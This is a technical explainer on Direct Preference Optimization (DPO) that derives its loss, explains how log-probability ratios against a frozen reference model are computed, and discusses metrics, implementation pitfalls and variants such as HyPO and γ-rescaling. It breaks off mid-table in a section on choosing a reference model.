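# Log-probability ratios in DPO: the role of the reference model, summing or averaging over tokens, and what the ratio measures

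## The DPO objective and how its log-probability ratio is computed

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward. DPO skips both stages. Its loss uses the policy, which is the model being trained, and a reference model, which is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before DPO training. The loss measures how much more likely the preferred answer is under the policy than under the reference, and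 compares this with the same figure for the other answer.

In the 2023 experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning or better. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summary to a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at its best setting. Developers of open models began using DPO in autumn 2023. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant. DPO is still used, but it is less central than it was. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among its 2025 users and judges that it leads to a solid model but not the best one.

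### Log-probabilities of tokens and of whole responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the response tokens before it. This includes the special token that ends the response. For long responses, the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The sum is the sequence log-probability. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and a difference of 1 nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

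Sequence log-probabilities look alarming at first sight. A response at −30 nats has a probability of roughly one in ten trillion, yet it may be quite ordinary text: 20 tokens with a probability of 0.22 each come to that. It therefore helps to set a response's log-probability against a baseline, and in DPO the reference model supplies one. The log-ratio of a response is

log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x),

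where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. A log-ratio of +2 means that the policy gives the response about 7.4 times the probability that the reference gives it.

Both models normally start as copies of a model that developers have trained to reproduce example responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO then trains one copy as the policy and keeps the other unchanged as the reference, although other choices of reference are possible.

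### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Most papers call the two responses y_w and y_l, for winner and loser. In one of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic in which people had picked the better of two final replies. In most of today's popular datasets, according to Lambert, a strong language model picks the better response.

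To learn from such choices one needs an assumption about where they come from. Bradley and Terry supplied the usual one in 1952, for paired comparisons in general. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and the probability that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

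Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The formula allows for judges who sometimes pick the worse response, but it can't represent circular preferences because each response has a single score. In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs by maximizing the probability of the observed choices under this formula. DPO uses the same formula and fitting principle but replaces the reward model with the language model itself, which the derivation below justifies.

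### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

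The optimum of this objective has a closed form, and four moves lead to it. First, put both terms under one average, over responses sampled from the policy: maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Second, divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. Third, fold the reward into the logarithm, which gives the average of

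log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

If the denominator were a probability distribution, this average would be a KL divergence, whose minimum is zero, reached only when the two distributions are identical. The denominator is not one, because its values do not sum to 1 over all responses. The fourth move is to divide it by whatever they do sum to,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

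known as the partition function. Doing so leaves a term −log Z(x) over, but that term does not depend on the policy and so has no effect on which policy is best. The best policy for the reward r, written π_r, is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose only two responses exist, with reference probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and rewards 0 and 1. At β = 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. At β = 0.5, the second response becomes more likely than the first, with probabilities 0.35 and 0.65. At β = 0.1, the second response has nearly all the probability.

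Nobody can use this formula directly on a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens, and Z(x) runs over all of them and over every other length as well. Rafailov and colleagues instead read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x).

The optimal policy therefore determines the reward it is optimal for, apart from the second term. In the two-response case at β = 1, the log-ratios are −0.295 and +0.705, and adding log Z = 0.295 to each gives the original rewards of 0 and 1.

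The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), and it drops out of the subtraction. What remains contains nothing that a computer cannot evaluate. Put the trainable policy in the place of the optimal one, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

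loss = −log σ( β · [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Each of the two terms inside σ is an implicit reward, equal to β times a log-ratio, and the difference between them is the margin. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

This loss has no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. RLHF samples from the policy to measure how far it has drifted from the reference, but DPO does not. Its loss is instead derived from the solution to a KL-penalized problem and keeps that penalty's coefficient, β. To reach a margin of 2, where the observed choice has a probability of 88% under the fitted model, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 nats at β = 0.1 but by 4 nats at β = 0.5. A larger β therefore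 lets training settle closer to the reference. The 2023 paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the Reddit summaries.

The running example is a pair of responses. The chosen response has 20 tokens and a sequence log-probability of −30 under the policy and −34 under the reference. The rejected response has 5 tokens and a sequence log-probability of −8 under the policy and −10 under the reference. The log-ratios are +4 and +2, so the chosen response is about 55 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, and the rejected one about 7 times as likely. With β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2, σ(0.2) is 0.55, and the loss is 0.598.

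### The price of the cancellation

Because Z(x) cancels, DPO's scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the Bradley-Terry probabilities nor the optimal policy. In the two-response case, rewards of 5 and 6 lead to the same policy as rewards of 0 and 1.

Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. They prove that, as long as the reference model gives every response some probability, each group of equivalent reward functions has exactly one member of the form β times a log-ratio. DPO can therefore express every pattern of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can, but it does not preserve the level of the scores. It picks the member for which Z(x) equals 1, a condition unrelated to how good the answers to that prompt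 are.

Implicit rewards can be reliably compared only between responses to the same prompt. If a response to one prompt has an implicit reward of 0.4 and a response to a different prompt has 0.1, the first is not necessarily the better answer, because the unknown constants for the two prompts may differ by more than 0.3. These constants cannot be determined from the training data, since both responses in a pair always share a prompt.

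### The gradient and its weight

The gradient is the direction in which one training step moves the policy's parameters. Write u for the margin. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities change with the parameters. For one pair this gives

gradient of loss = −β · σ(−u) · [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so the bracketed term pushes towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor σ(−u) weights the pair. It is 0.5 when the margin is zero, 0.88 when the implicit rewards favor the rejected response by 2, and 0.12 when they favor the chosen response by 2. In the running example it is 0.45. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore contribute less, although their weight never reaches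 zero.

The reference model no longer appears in the bracket. It affects training only through the weight, so removing the weight would also remove the reference model's influence. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and report that the language model could degenerate. The appendix of their paper swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside σ; the form in the main text, which Lambert derives again step by step, is correct.

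### Computing the ratio

For each pair, a program computes four numbers, the log-probabilities of two responses under two models. To compute each one, it joins the prompt and the response into one sequence of tokens and runs the sequence through the model. At each position, it converts the model's raw outputs (logits) into log-probabilities and picks out the one for the token that actually comes next. Because the logits at one position predict the following token, the program has to shift the logits and the tokens by one place relative to each other. It then adds up the values for the response tokens. DPO as published uses this sum, while some variants divide it by the number of tokens.

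The loss code is then only a few lines long, but two of its variable names can be confusing. In the code that Rafailov and colleagues published, `pi_logratios` is the policy's log-probability of the chosen response minus its log-probability of the rejected one, and `ref_logratios` is the same difference for the reference model. Neither is a log-ratio between policy and reference. In the running example, the two variables are −22 and −24. Their difference is 2, the same as the difference between the policy-to-reference log-ratios of +4 and +2, so the loss is the same.

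Most errors arise earlier, when the two models do not score the same text or the sum does not cover the right tokens.

The formula uses the probability of the response given the prompt, so the sum should exclude the prompt's tokens. Including them by mistake is easy to miss because both responses follow the same prompt, so in a plain sum its contribution cancels from the margin and the loss stays correct. However, the separate implicit rewards will be wrong, and so will anything divided by the number of tokens. It also matters where the prompt ends and the response begins, because many tokenisers treat a word with and without a leading space as different tokens. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation for its widely used training library TRL (*DPO Trainer*), the prompt is "The sky is" and the chosen response is " blue.", with the space at the start of the response. If the text is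 split in the wrong place, the response may get a low probability just because of the split.

A chat template wraps a conversation in fixed markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. TRL applies the template automatically to conversational data but leaves plain text unchanged. A custom script that later scores responses needs to reproduce the same template for both models. Otherwise, the scores partly reflect how unfamiliar formatting affects each model.

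**Padding and the end of the response.** Programs pad short sequences with filler tokens so that all sequences in a batch have the same length. The sum has to exclude this padding but include the token that ends the response, because that token's log-probability reflects how likely the response is to stop there under the model. Some tokenisers have no padding token, and for these TRL uses the end-of-sequence token as filler. A custom script that excludes every token with the padding token's ID will then also exclude the real end of the response, so it is safer to mask by position.

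By default, TRL truncates sequences to 1,024 tokens and keeps the start. A long response can lose its ending, including its end token, so the computed log-probability covers only an opening that many different responses could share. Within a preference pair, the longer response may be cut while the shorter one stays whole. If the prompt fills the whole window, no response tokens remain to score. At a minimum, practitioners should truncate identically for the policy and the reference model and count the affected pairs. Hugging Face advises turning truncation off for vision-language models because it may remove image tokens.

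**Numerical precision.** Training commonly runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant digits. A response of 500 tokens at −1.5 nats each has a sequence log-probability of −750. Near that value, adjacent bfloat16 numbers are 4 nats apart, which is as large as the larger log-ratio in the running example. The sum and the step from logits to log-probabilities therefore both need 32-bit numbers, which are less than 0.0001 apart at that size. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.loss_functions* converts to 32 bits before computing any log-probability in a loss for policy-gradient training. Conversion cannot recover digits already lost in the model's own arithmetic, so both models should also run in the same format.

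Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so two identical models would assign different log-probabilities to the same response. TRL disables dropout in both models by default.

Since the reference model never changes, a program can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and store them. According to Lambert, this halves peak memory use. TRL offers this as an option, off by default, and does not allow it when the trainer updates the reference model during training. The stored values are valid only for the exact text, template and truncation used to compute them.

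### The first loss should be ln 2

If the policy and reference model start out identical, every log-ratio and every margin is zero before the first update. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the initial loss is −log 0.5 = ln 2, or about 0.693. This value doesn't depend on β or the data, so checking for it is a quick test of the whole procedure.

A different value means that the two models are not identical or that the program does not treat them identically. The policy may come from the SFT checkpoint and the reference from the base model. The stored reference values may have been computed with another template or truncation length. Dropout may be active. In TRL, the two models may also differ in numerical precision, because the trainer loads a model given by name in 32-bit format unless the user specifies another, while a reference loaded by hand uses the format in its configuration file. If the user trains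 an adapter (a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model), it may already have been trained before, in which case the policy does differ from the base model.

The size and direction of the deviation from 0.693 help identify the cause. Random disagreement, such as dropout produces, raises the average loss, because a negative margin adds more to the loss than an equal positive margin removes. The rise is about one eighth of the variance of the margins. With β = 0.1 and differences between log-ratios that have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 nats, the loss starts at 0.698, which few people would notice. Checking the log-ratios directly is more reliable, since they should be zero up to rounding. A starting loss clearly below 0.693 means that the policy already favours the chosen responses more than the reference does, as one would expect if the policy has had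 SFT on similar data and the reference, by mistake, has not.

The first logged loss can also differ from ln 2 for harmless reasons. TRL reports the average loss over a logging interval, by default ten steps, so the first printed value already includes some training. In a sample log in walkinglabs' tutorial *Training Metrics*, the first entry is 0.6821 at step 5. Evaluating before the first step gives the loss without any training. The starting value of ln 2 also applies only to the standard loss. IPO, a variant, uses the squared distance between the difference of log-ratios and a target of 1/(2β), so the same untrained model has a loss of 25 at β = 0.1.

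Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because identical models give a loss of ln 2 even if the chosen and rejected columns are swapped, both models receive the same wrong template, or the mask leaves out the end token for both. The reliable way to find these errors is to decode a few examples back into text, with the mask visible, and read them.

### The metrics a training library logs

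TRL records the following values, among others. The right-hand column gives what each would be for the running example alone.

| Logged name | Definition | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| loss | average DPO loss over the logging interval | 0.598 |
| rewards/chosen | average implicit reward of the chosen responses | 0.4 |
| rewards/rejected | average implicit reward of the rejected responses | 0.2 |
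| rewards/margins | average difference between the two | 0.2 |
| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward | 1 |
| logps/chosen | average log-probability of the chosen response under the policy | −30 as a sum, −1.5 per token |
| logps/rejected | the same for the rejected response | −8 as a sum, −1.6 per token |

The last two rows have two values because Hugging Face defines these metrics as the average log-probability assigned "to the tokens" of a response, which could mean either one. Testing a single example with a known sum will show which one an installed version uses. The library also logs the average logits of each response, which are hard to interpret because adding a constant to all logits at a position doesn't change any probability. It also logs the entropy of the policy's prediction at each token, which is high when the policy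 spreads its probability over many tokens, and the share of tokens at which the policy's top prediction matches the chosen response.

The definition of reward accuracy (rewards/accuracies) in the table does not count a tie as a success, so at the very start of training, when the two models are identical, it should be 0 and not 0.5. In practice, rounding noise may break the ties and give almost any value. Neither result indicates a problem.

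The average margin does not determine the average loss. In the walkinglabs log, the average margin at step 5 is 0.0312. A single pair with that margin would have a loss of 0.678, but the logged average loss is 0.682. The average loss is never below the loss at the average margin, for the same reason that random disagreement raises the starting value. A large gap between the two indicates that margins vary widely from pair to pair.

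Names and scales differ between libraries. The *dpo guide* for Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, defines the margin as the average difference between chosen and rejected rewards, much as TRL does. In its sample log, however, the chosen reward is 0.0536, the rejected reward is 0.0322 and the margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of the difference. Perhaps the code multiplies by a β of 0.1 a second time. Margins reported by different libraries are therefore not comparable until each has been recomputed by subtracting the rejected reward from the chosen one.

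## What the reference model does to each preference pair

In the running example, the margin is positive and the reward accuracy is 1, yet the policy still gives the rejected response about 3.6 billion (e²²) times the probability of the chosen one. Their sequence log-probabilities are −8 and −30, respectively. This can happen because DPO measures the policy's preference relative to the reference model's, and the reference model favoured the rejected response even more strongly.

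### A fixed offset for each pair

The loss contains four log-probabilities. Grouping them by model instead of by response gives two differences:

Δ_π = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x),

Δ_ref = log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x).

A model with a positive difference gives the chosen response the higher probability. These are the `pi_logratios` and `ref_logratios` of the published code, −22 and −24 in the running example. The loss for one pair becomes

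loss = −log σ( β · (Δ_π − Δ_ref) ).

Training changes only Δ_π. The reference model is frozen, so Δ_ref is a fixed offset for each pair, but it varies between pairs. The margin is positive whenever Δ_π exceeds Δ_ref, whatever their signs. If Δ_ref = −24, a policy with Δ_π = −23 has a positive margin, even though it gives the rejected response a log-probability 23 nats higher than the chosen one. If Δ_ref = +5, a policy with Δ_π = +3 has a negative margin, even though it gives the chosen response the higher probability.

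*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a ranking loss with a target. As β grows, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, Δ_ref − Δ_π), which is zero once the policy's difference reaches the reference's. If the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the target is negative. At ordinary values of β, training keeps pushing the policy's difference beyond the target, but less and less strongly.

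*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that without the offset, a preference loss could reward responses that were already likely under the base model, when the aim is to reward a change in preference.

When the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every pair has the same initial gradient weight of 0.5, so the offset does not put wrongly ranked pairs at a disadvantage at the first step. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) states that a pair the reference ranks wrongly sits nearer the flat part of the sigmoid, where gradients are small, but this is not true at that starting point. Wrongly ranked pairs are difficult because Δ_π has to rise by the full size of Δ_ref before the ranking changes, and the gradient weight shrinks as Δ_π rises.

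### Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy

Reward accuracy, which training libraries log, is the share of pairs where Δ_π exceeds Δ_ref. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs where Δ_π is at least zero. The running example succeeds on reward accuracy and fails on ranking accuracy, and the opposite is true of the pair with Δ_ref = +5 and Δ_π = +3.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) present the main study of the gap between them in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because a deployed model samples from the policy, not from the ratio of policy to reference. But they do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality.

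The table above does not include ranking accuracy. It has to be computed from the two log-probabilities of each pair, because batch averages do not show how many pairs are ranked correctly.

### The loss at which a ranking flips

The reference model's log-ratio of rejected to chosen is c = −Δ_ref, which is positive when the reference assigns the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Chen and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that the policy ranks a pair correctly if and only if the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc).

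The loss is −log σ(β(Δ_π + c)). Since −log σ(z) strictly decreases as z increases, the loss is at most −log σ(βc) exactly when β(Δ_π + c) ≥ βc. Because β is positive, this is equivalent to Δ_π ≥ 0, the definition of a correct ranking.

In the running example, c = 24 nats and β = 0.1, so βc = 2.4 and the loss must fall from its starting value of 0.693 to about 0.087. With 2 of the 24 nats made up, the loss is 0.598. The values below also use β = 0.1.

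| c in nats | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 24 | 0.087 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

If the reference model already ranks the pair correctly, any loss up to ln 2 guarantees that the policy does too. If the reference gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 nats higher than the preferred one, the pair contributes almost nothing to the gradient by the time the policy's ranking flips.

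Such distances are common in the Anthropic dialogues that Chen and colleagues used, where c runs into the hundreds, both positive and negative. One of their hardest pairs has c = 457.6. The user has just said they will check a review site for VPN services. The chosen response is a paragraph of well over 100 words on how to compare providers, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." At the best checkpoint, the loss on this pair averaged 3.05 over three training runs. That loss corresponds to a margin of about −3, so relative to the reference, the policy had moved away from the chosen response.

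Much of that c comes from the difference in length, because every extra token lowers a sequence's log-probability. This is also true in the running example, where the reference gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −1.7 per token and the rejected one −2.0, so averaging over tokens would already rank the pair correctly.

The theorem is an identity that gives the loss required for a flip, but it doesn't show whether training reaches that loss. It therefore doesn't prove that even mild errors in the reference model can make a flip "virtually impossible", although Chen and colleagues present it as proof. Their experiments support that claim.

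### How often training flips a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues, with three random seeds each. Each model went through SFT and then DPO, with five passes over the data for the two smaller models and one for Llama. The researchers drew 1,000 training pairs at random and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy ranked them correctly.

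When Pythia 2.8B reached its lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected the ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Until then, the loss had fallen and the margin had grown steadily, even on the pairs that stayed wrong. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, by which point a practitioner would normally have stopped training. These were training pairs, so poor generalisation cannot explain the result. However, all the runs use one dataset, which the paper lists as a limitation.

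The paper also evaluated ten reference models and four preference-tuned ones on 1,000 examples from each of six datasets. The ranges below cover the four tuned models (Zephyr 7B DPO, Tülu 2 DPO 7B, Gemma 7B IT and Llama 2 7B Chat).

| Dataset | Ranking accuracy, summed log-probabilities | Ranking accuracy, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues (test) | 46–47% | 51–53% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (test) | 23–24% | 43–45% |
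| Alpaca Farm (validation, ties removed) | 39–42% | 53–56% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise | 75–80% | 57–95% |

The paper's main finding is that most tuned models score below 60%, with or without length normalisation. The synthetic dataset is a clear exception. On UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with four responses to each prompt, models scored between 1% and 4%, but they had to put all four responses in the right order, which a random guess does about 4% of the time.

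Values far below 50% in the middle column reflect response length more than a failure to favor better responses, because chosen responses tend to be longer. Comparing a tuned model with its own starting point is more informative. On the Anthropic test set, Zephyr went from 46.2% after SFT to 46.5% after DPO by summed log-probabilities, and from 49.5% to 50.9% per token. This comparison is still indirect evidence, because the training data of many of these models is undocumented and may not resemble the test pairs.

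Results are similar for newer and slightly larger models. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on Llama 3 8B with UltraFeedback, reduced to one pair per prompt. The trained model's ranking accuracy was 55.9% on held-out pairs. They also computed Δ_ref over the training pairs for three reference models. Even the strongest, which had already had preference training, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

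### What the KL penalty prescribes

A natural reply is that none of this is a malfunction. The objective behind DPO trades reward against distance from the reference, so its best policy ought to keep part of the reference's preferences. Chen and colleagues derive how large a part. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen response and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the optimum of both RLHF and DPO satisfies

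Δ_π = Δ_ref + (1/β) · log( α / (1 − α) ).

At β = 0.1, an 80% majority moves the optimum by 13.9 nats. In the running example that gives Δ_π = −10.1, so the ideal policy would still make the rejected response more than 20,000 times as likely as the chosen one. Only a majority of about 92% or more would reverse the ranking. A developer who finds this unacceptable would have to change the objective, β or the reference model, because better optimisation would not help.

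Yang and colleagues derive the same condition, but it does not support their conclusion that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives whenever the optimal policy favours the rejected response. The derivation of DPO requires only that the optimal policy's two log-ratios differ by the reward difference divided by β, which holds whatever the sign of Δ_π. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that the same policy is optimal for both methods when labels are drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The condition is better read as showing when that shared optimum ranks a pair wrongly. Yang and colleagues accept this for RLHF, calling it the optimal trade-off.

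Their remedy therefore adds to the objective a term that rewards Δ_π directly. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with a language model as judge, from 28.9% for DPO to 32.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark of everyday instructions, the win rate corrected for answer length rose from 25.1% to 26.6%.

The KL argument does not fully explain the experimental results. Chen and colleagues used the formula to compute the ranking accuracy an ideal policy would reach on Alpaca Farm, where four people had judged each pair. With summed log-probabilities, the median over several values of β was 99% or more for three of the four tuned models and 93% for Gemma. The measured accuracies were around 40%. Part of this gap comes from the paper's assumption that when all four raters prefer a response, 99.9% of people would, which at β = 0.1 permits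 a shift of 69 nats. If the true share were 80%, all four raters would still prefer that response 41% of the time, and the permitted shift would be only 14 nats. The ideal accuracies are therefore probably too high, but four votes per pair are too few to determine by how much.

Most training sets have only one label per pair, which makes the formula an even looser guide to Δ_π. Taken literally, one label means α = 1, which makes Δ_π infinite. The loss on such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. The trade-off at 80% or 92% can emerge only if the model generalises across similar pairs with conflicting labels. A pair's final margin depends largely on when training stops.

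The loss also constrains only the responses in the data. Kim and colleagues show that a policy can minimise it while behaving arbitrarily on every other response, whereas RLHF's penalty applies to everything the policy generates.

### Rescaling the offset

Chen and colleagues tested a weaker or stronger offset by multiplying it by a factor γ:

loss = −log σ( β · (Δ_π − γ · Δ_ref) ).

Standard DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference. In Theorem 4.1, c becomes γc. With γ = 0.5, the running example flips at a loss of 0.263 instead of 0.087, and the gradient weight at the flip is 0.23 instead of 0.08. However, the starting loss is no longer ln 2 (for this pair it would be 1.46), so the check on the first loss has to be run with γ = 1.

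The paper tested whether more flips produce better text by comparing ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of 500 responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to the reference model's. During one pass of ordinary DPO on Pythia 2.8B, both rose at first. Then ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. Win rate varied by only about three percentage points over the whole run, and with 500 responses each value has a standard error of about two points, so this run alone is weak evidence.

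In a second, wider-ranging experiment, the authors trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of γ from 0 to 2, and win rates were between roughly 60% and 85%. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose and fell together at γ of 1.25 and above, where the weights stayed closer to the reference model's, but not when the weights had moved further away. The authors suspect that increasing the margin too much damages abilities the model learned in pre-training.

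One possible reason is that using γ · Δ_ref is the same as running DPO with a different reference, proportional to π_ref raised to the power γ. For γ below 1, this new reference is a flatter version of π_ref that gives unlikely text more probability. The underlying objective then has a KL penalty of strength βγ and a bonus of strength β(1 − γ) for spreading probability widely. A smaller γ therefore weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference and also favours randomness. At γ = 0, only the reward distinguishes fluent text from gibberish in the objective.

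Cho's 2024 blog post *Continued musing on DPO* also gives the reference a separate coefficient, but for a different reason. He writes the argument of σ as β · Δ_π − γ · Δ_ref, so his γ equals β times the factor used by Chen and colleagues. He objects that standard DPO forces γ = β, which leaves the scale of the reference uncontrolled. If one reference is proportional to another raised to a power α, both rank every pair the same way, but the first has differences Δ_ref that are α times as large. With α = 2, the offset in the running example goes from −24 to −48. Cho argues that if only the ranking matters, the two references should lead to roughly the same policy, and a free γ can cancel α.

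The premise is open to dispute, because the KL objective is meant to make it harder to move the policy away from a more confident reference. A single γ also cannot correct a reference that is overconfident on only some pairs.

Cho adds that DPO learns mostly from pairs the reference model already ranks correctly. He shows this for a version with a hinge loss, which is exactly zero once the target is met. He suggests that the original loss also starts near zero, but it starts at ln 2. The original loss does have this asymmetry when γ is larger than β, because wrongly ranked pairs then start with a positive argument and a small weight.

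### Clipping the offset

Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, replaces Δ_ref with max(0, Δ_ref), which keeps the offset where the reference agrees with the label and drops it where the reference disagrees. This is meant to prevent what they call premature satisfaction, in which the gradient fades while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In their example, β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_π = −1, and clipping raises the pair's weight from 0.12 under DPO to 0.73. In the running example, the weight rises from 0.45 to 0.90.

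A test of the clip alone on Llama 3 8B used the same SFT checkpoint, data and hyperparameters as DPO. Ranking accuracy ended at 60.4%, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred the HyPO model's answers to the DPO model's 55.9% of the time. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on benchmarks, comes from a fuller recipe that also uses a stronger reference and adds a constant margin. In an ablation on AlpacaEval 2, the clip alone beat DPO by an average of 4.7 percentage points, and the full recipe beat DPO by 8.9.

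Clipping departs from the KL objective in a way that rescaling does not. Suppose raters split evenly over two responses and the reference favours one of them by 24 nats. DPO's optimum keeps that preference at 24 nats. HyPO drops the offset for half the labels and keeps it for the other half, so its optimum is 12 nats, which moves the policy away from the reference even though the raters have no overall preference.

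Length may also contribute to HyPO's improvement over DPO. With summed log-probabilities, Δ_ref is often negative simply because the chosen response is longer, so the clip gives extra weight to many such pairs. In one of the four main settings, Mistral 7B Instruct, HyPO's raw win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but only 3.8 points higher after correction for length. The other three settings show no such gap.

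Two other proposals take the opposite approach. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, respond to the finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong pairs by giving less weight to pairs whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% for DPO to 54.7%, while a version that emphasised wrong pairs did worse than DPO. The comparison is uneven, because the two versions altered the loss by very different amounts, with exponents of 0.05 and 1. The result does not directly contradict HyPO either, because "wrong" here refers to the implicit rewards, so the running example counts as right for FocalPO but wrong for HyPO.

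The conflict is sharper over mislabelled pairs, because when a good reference disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues concede that their method could then amplify noise. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats labels that the model contradicts as possible errors and corrects for them, while leaving the other pairs at full weight. In simulations, its method had the lowest estimation error when 20% or 30% of labels were swapped. With clean labels, its error was slightly higher than DPO's (0.178 compared with 0.162).

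The right remedy therefore depends on why a dataset's Δ_ref values are negative. A developer can check this before training by computing Δ_ref for every pair from the stored reference log-probabilities and reading the most negative pairs. If the chosen responses in those pairs are good but long, the offset mostly reflects length. If they are worse than the rejected responses, clipping would strengthen the effect of the labeling errors.

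## Choosing a reference model, or training without one

The reference model sets the offset Δ_ref for each pair, so changing the reference changes DPO's target on the same data. The usual reference is a frozen copy of the SFT model. Researchers have also tried stronger models, references that change during training, references already trained on the preference data, several references at once, and no reference at all. The best β differs between these options, so β and the reference should be chosen together.

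### A frozen copy of the SFT model

Using a copy of the starting policy as the reference requires no other model and makes it possible to check that the first loss is ln 2. But DPO then penalises every move away from the model it is meant to improve. How much this matters depends on β.

In the main controlled study, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Liu, Liu and Cohan trained two 7-billion-parameter models, mistral-7b (the SFT model behind Zephyr) and tulu-2-7b (built on Llama 2), on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained for three passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. The scores below are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against its own. The accuracies are measured on the UltraFeedback validation set.

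| β | mistral-7b: score | reward accuracy | ranking accuracy | tulu-2-7b: score | reward accuracy | ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% | 8.50 | – | 43.9% |
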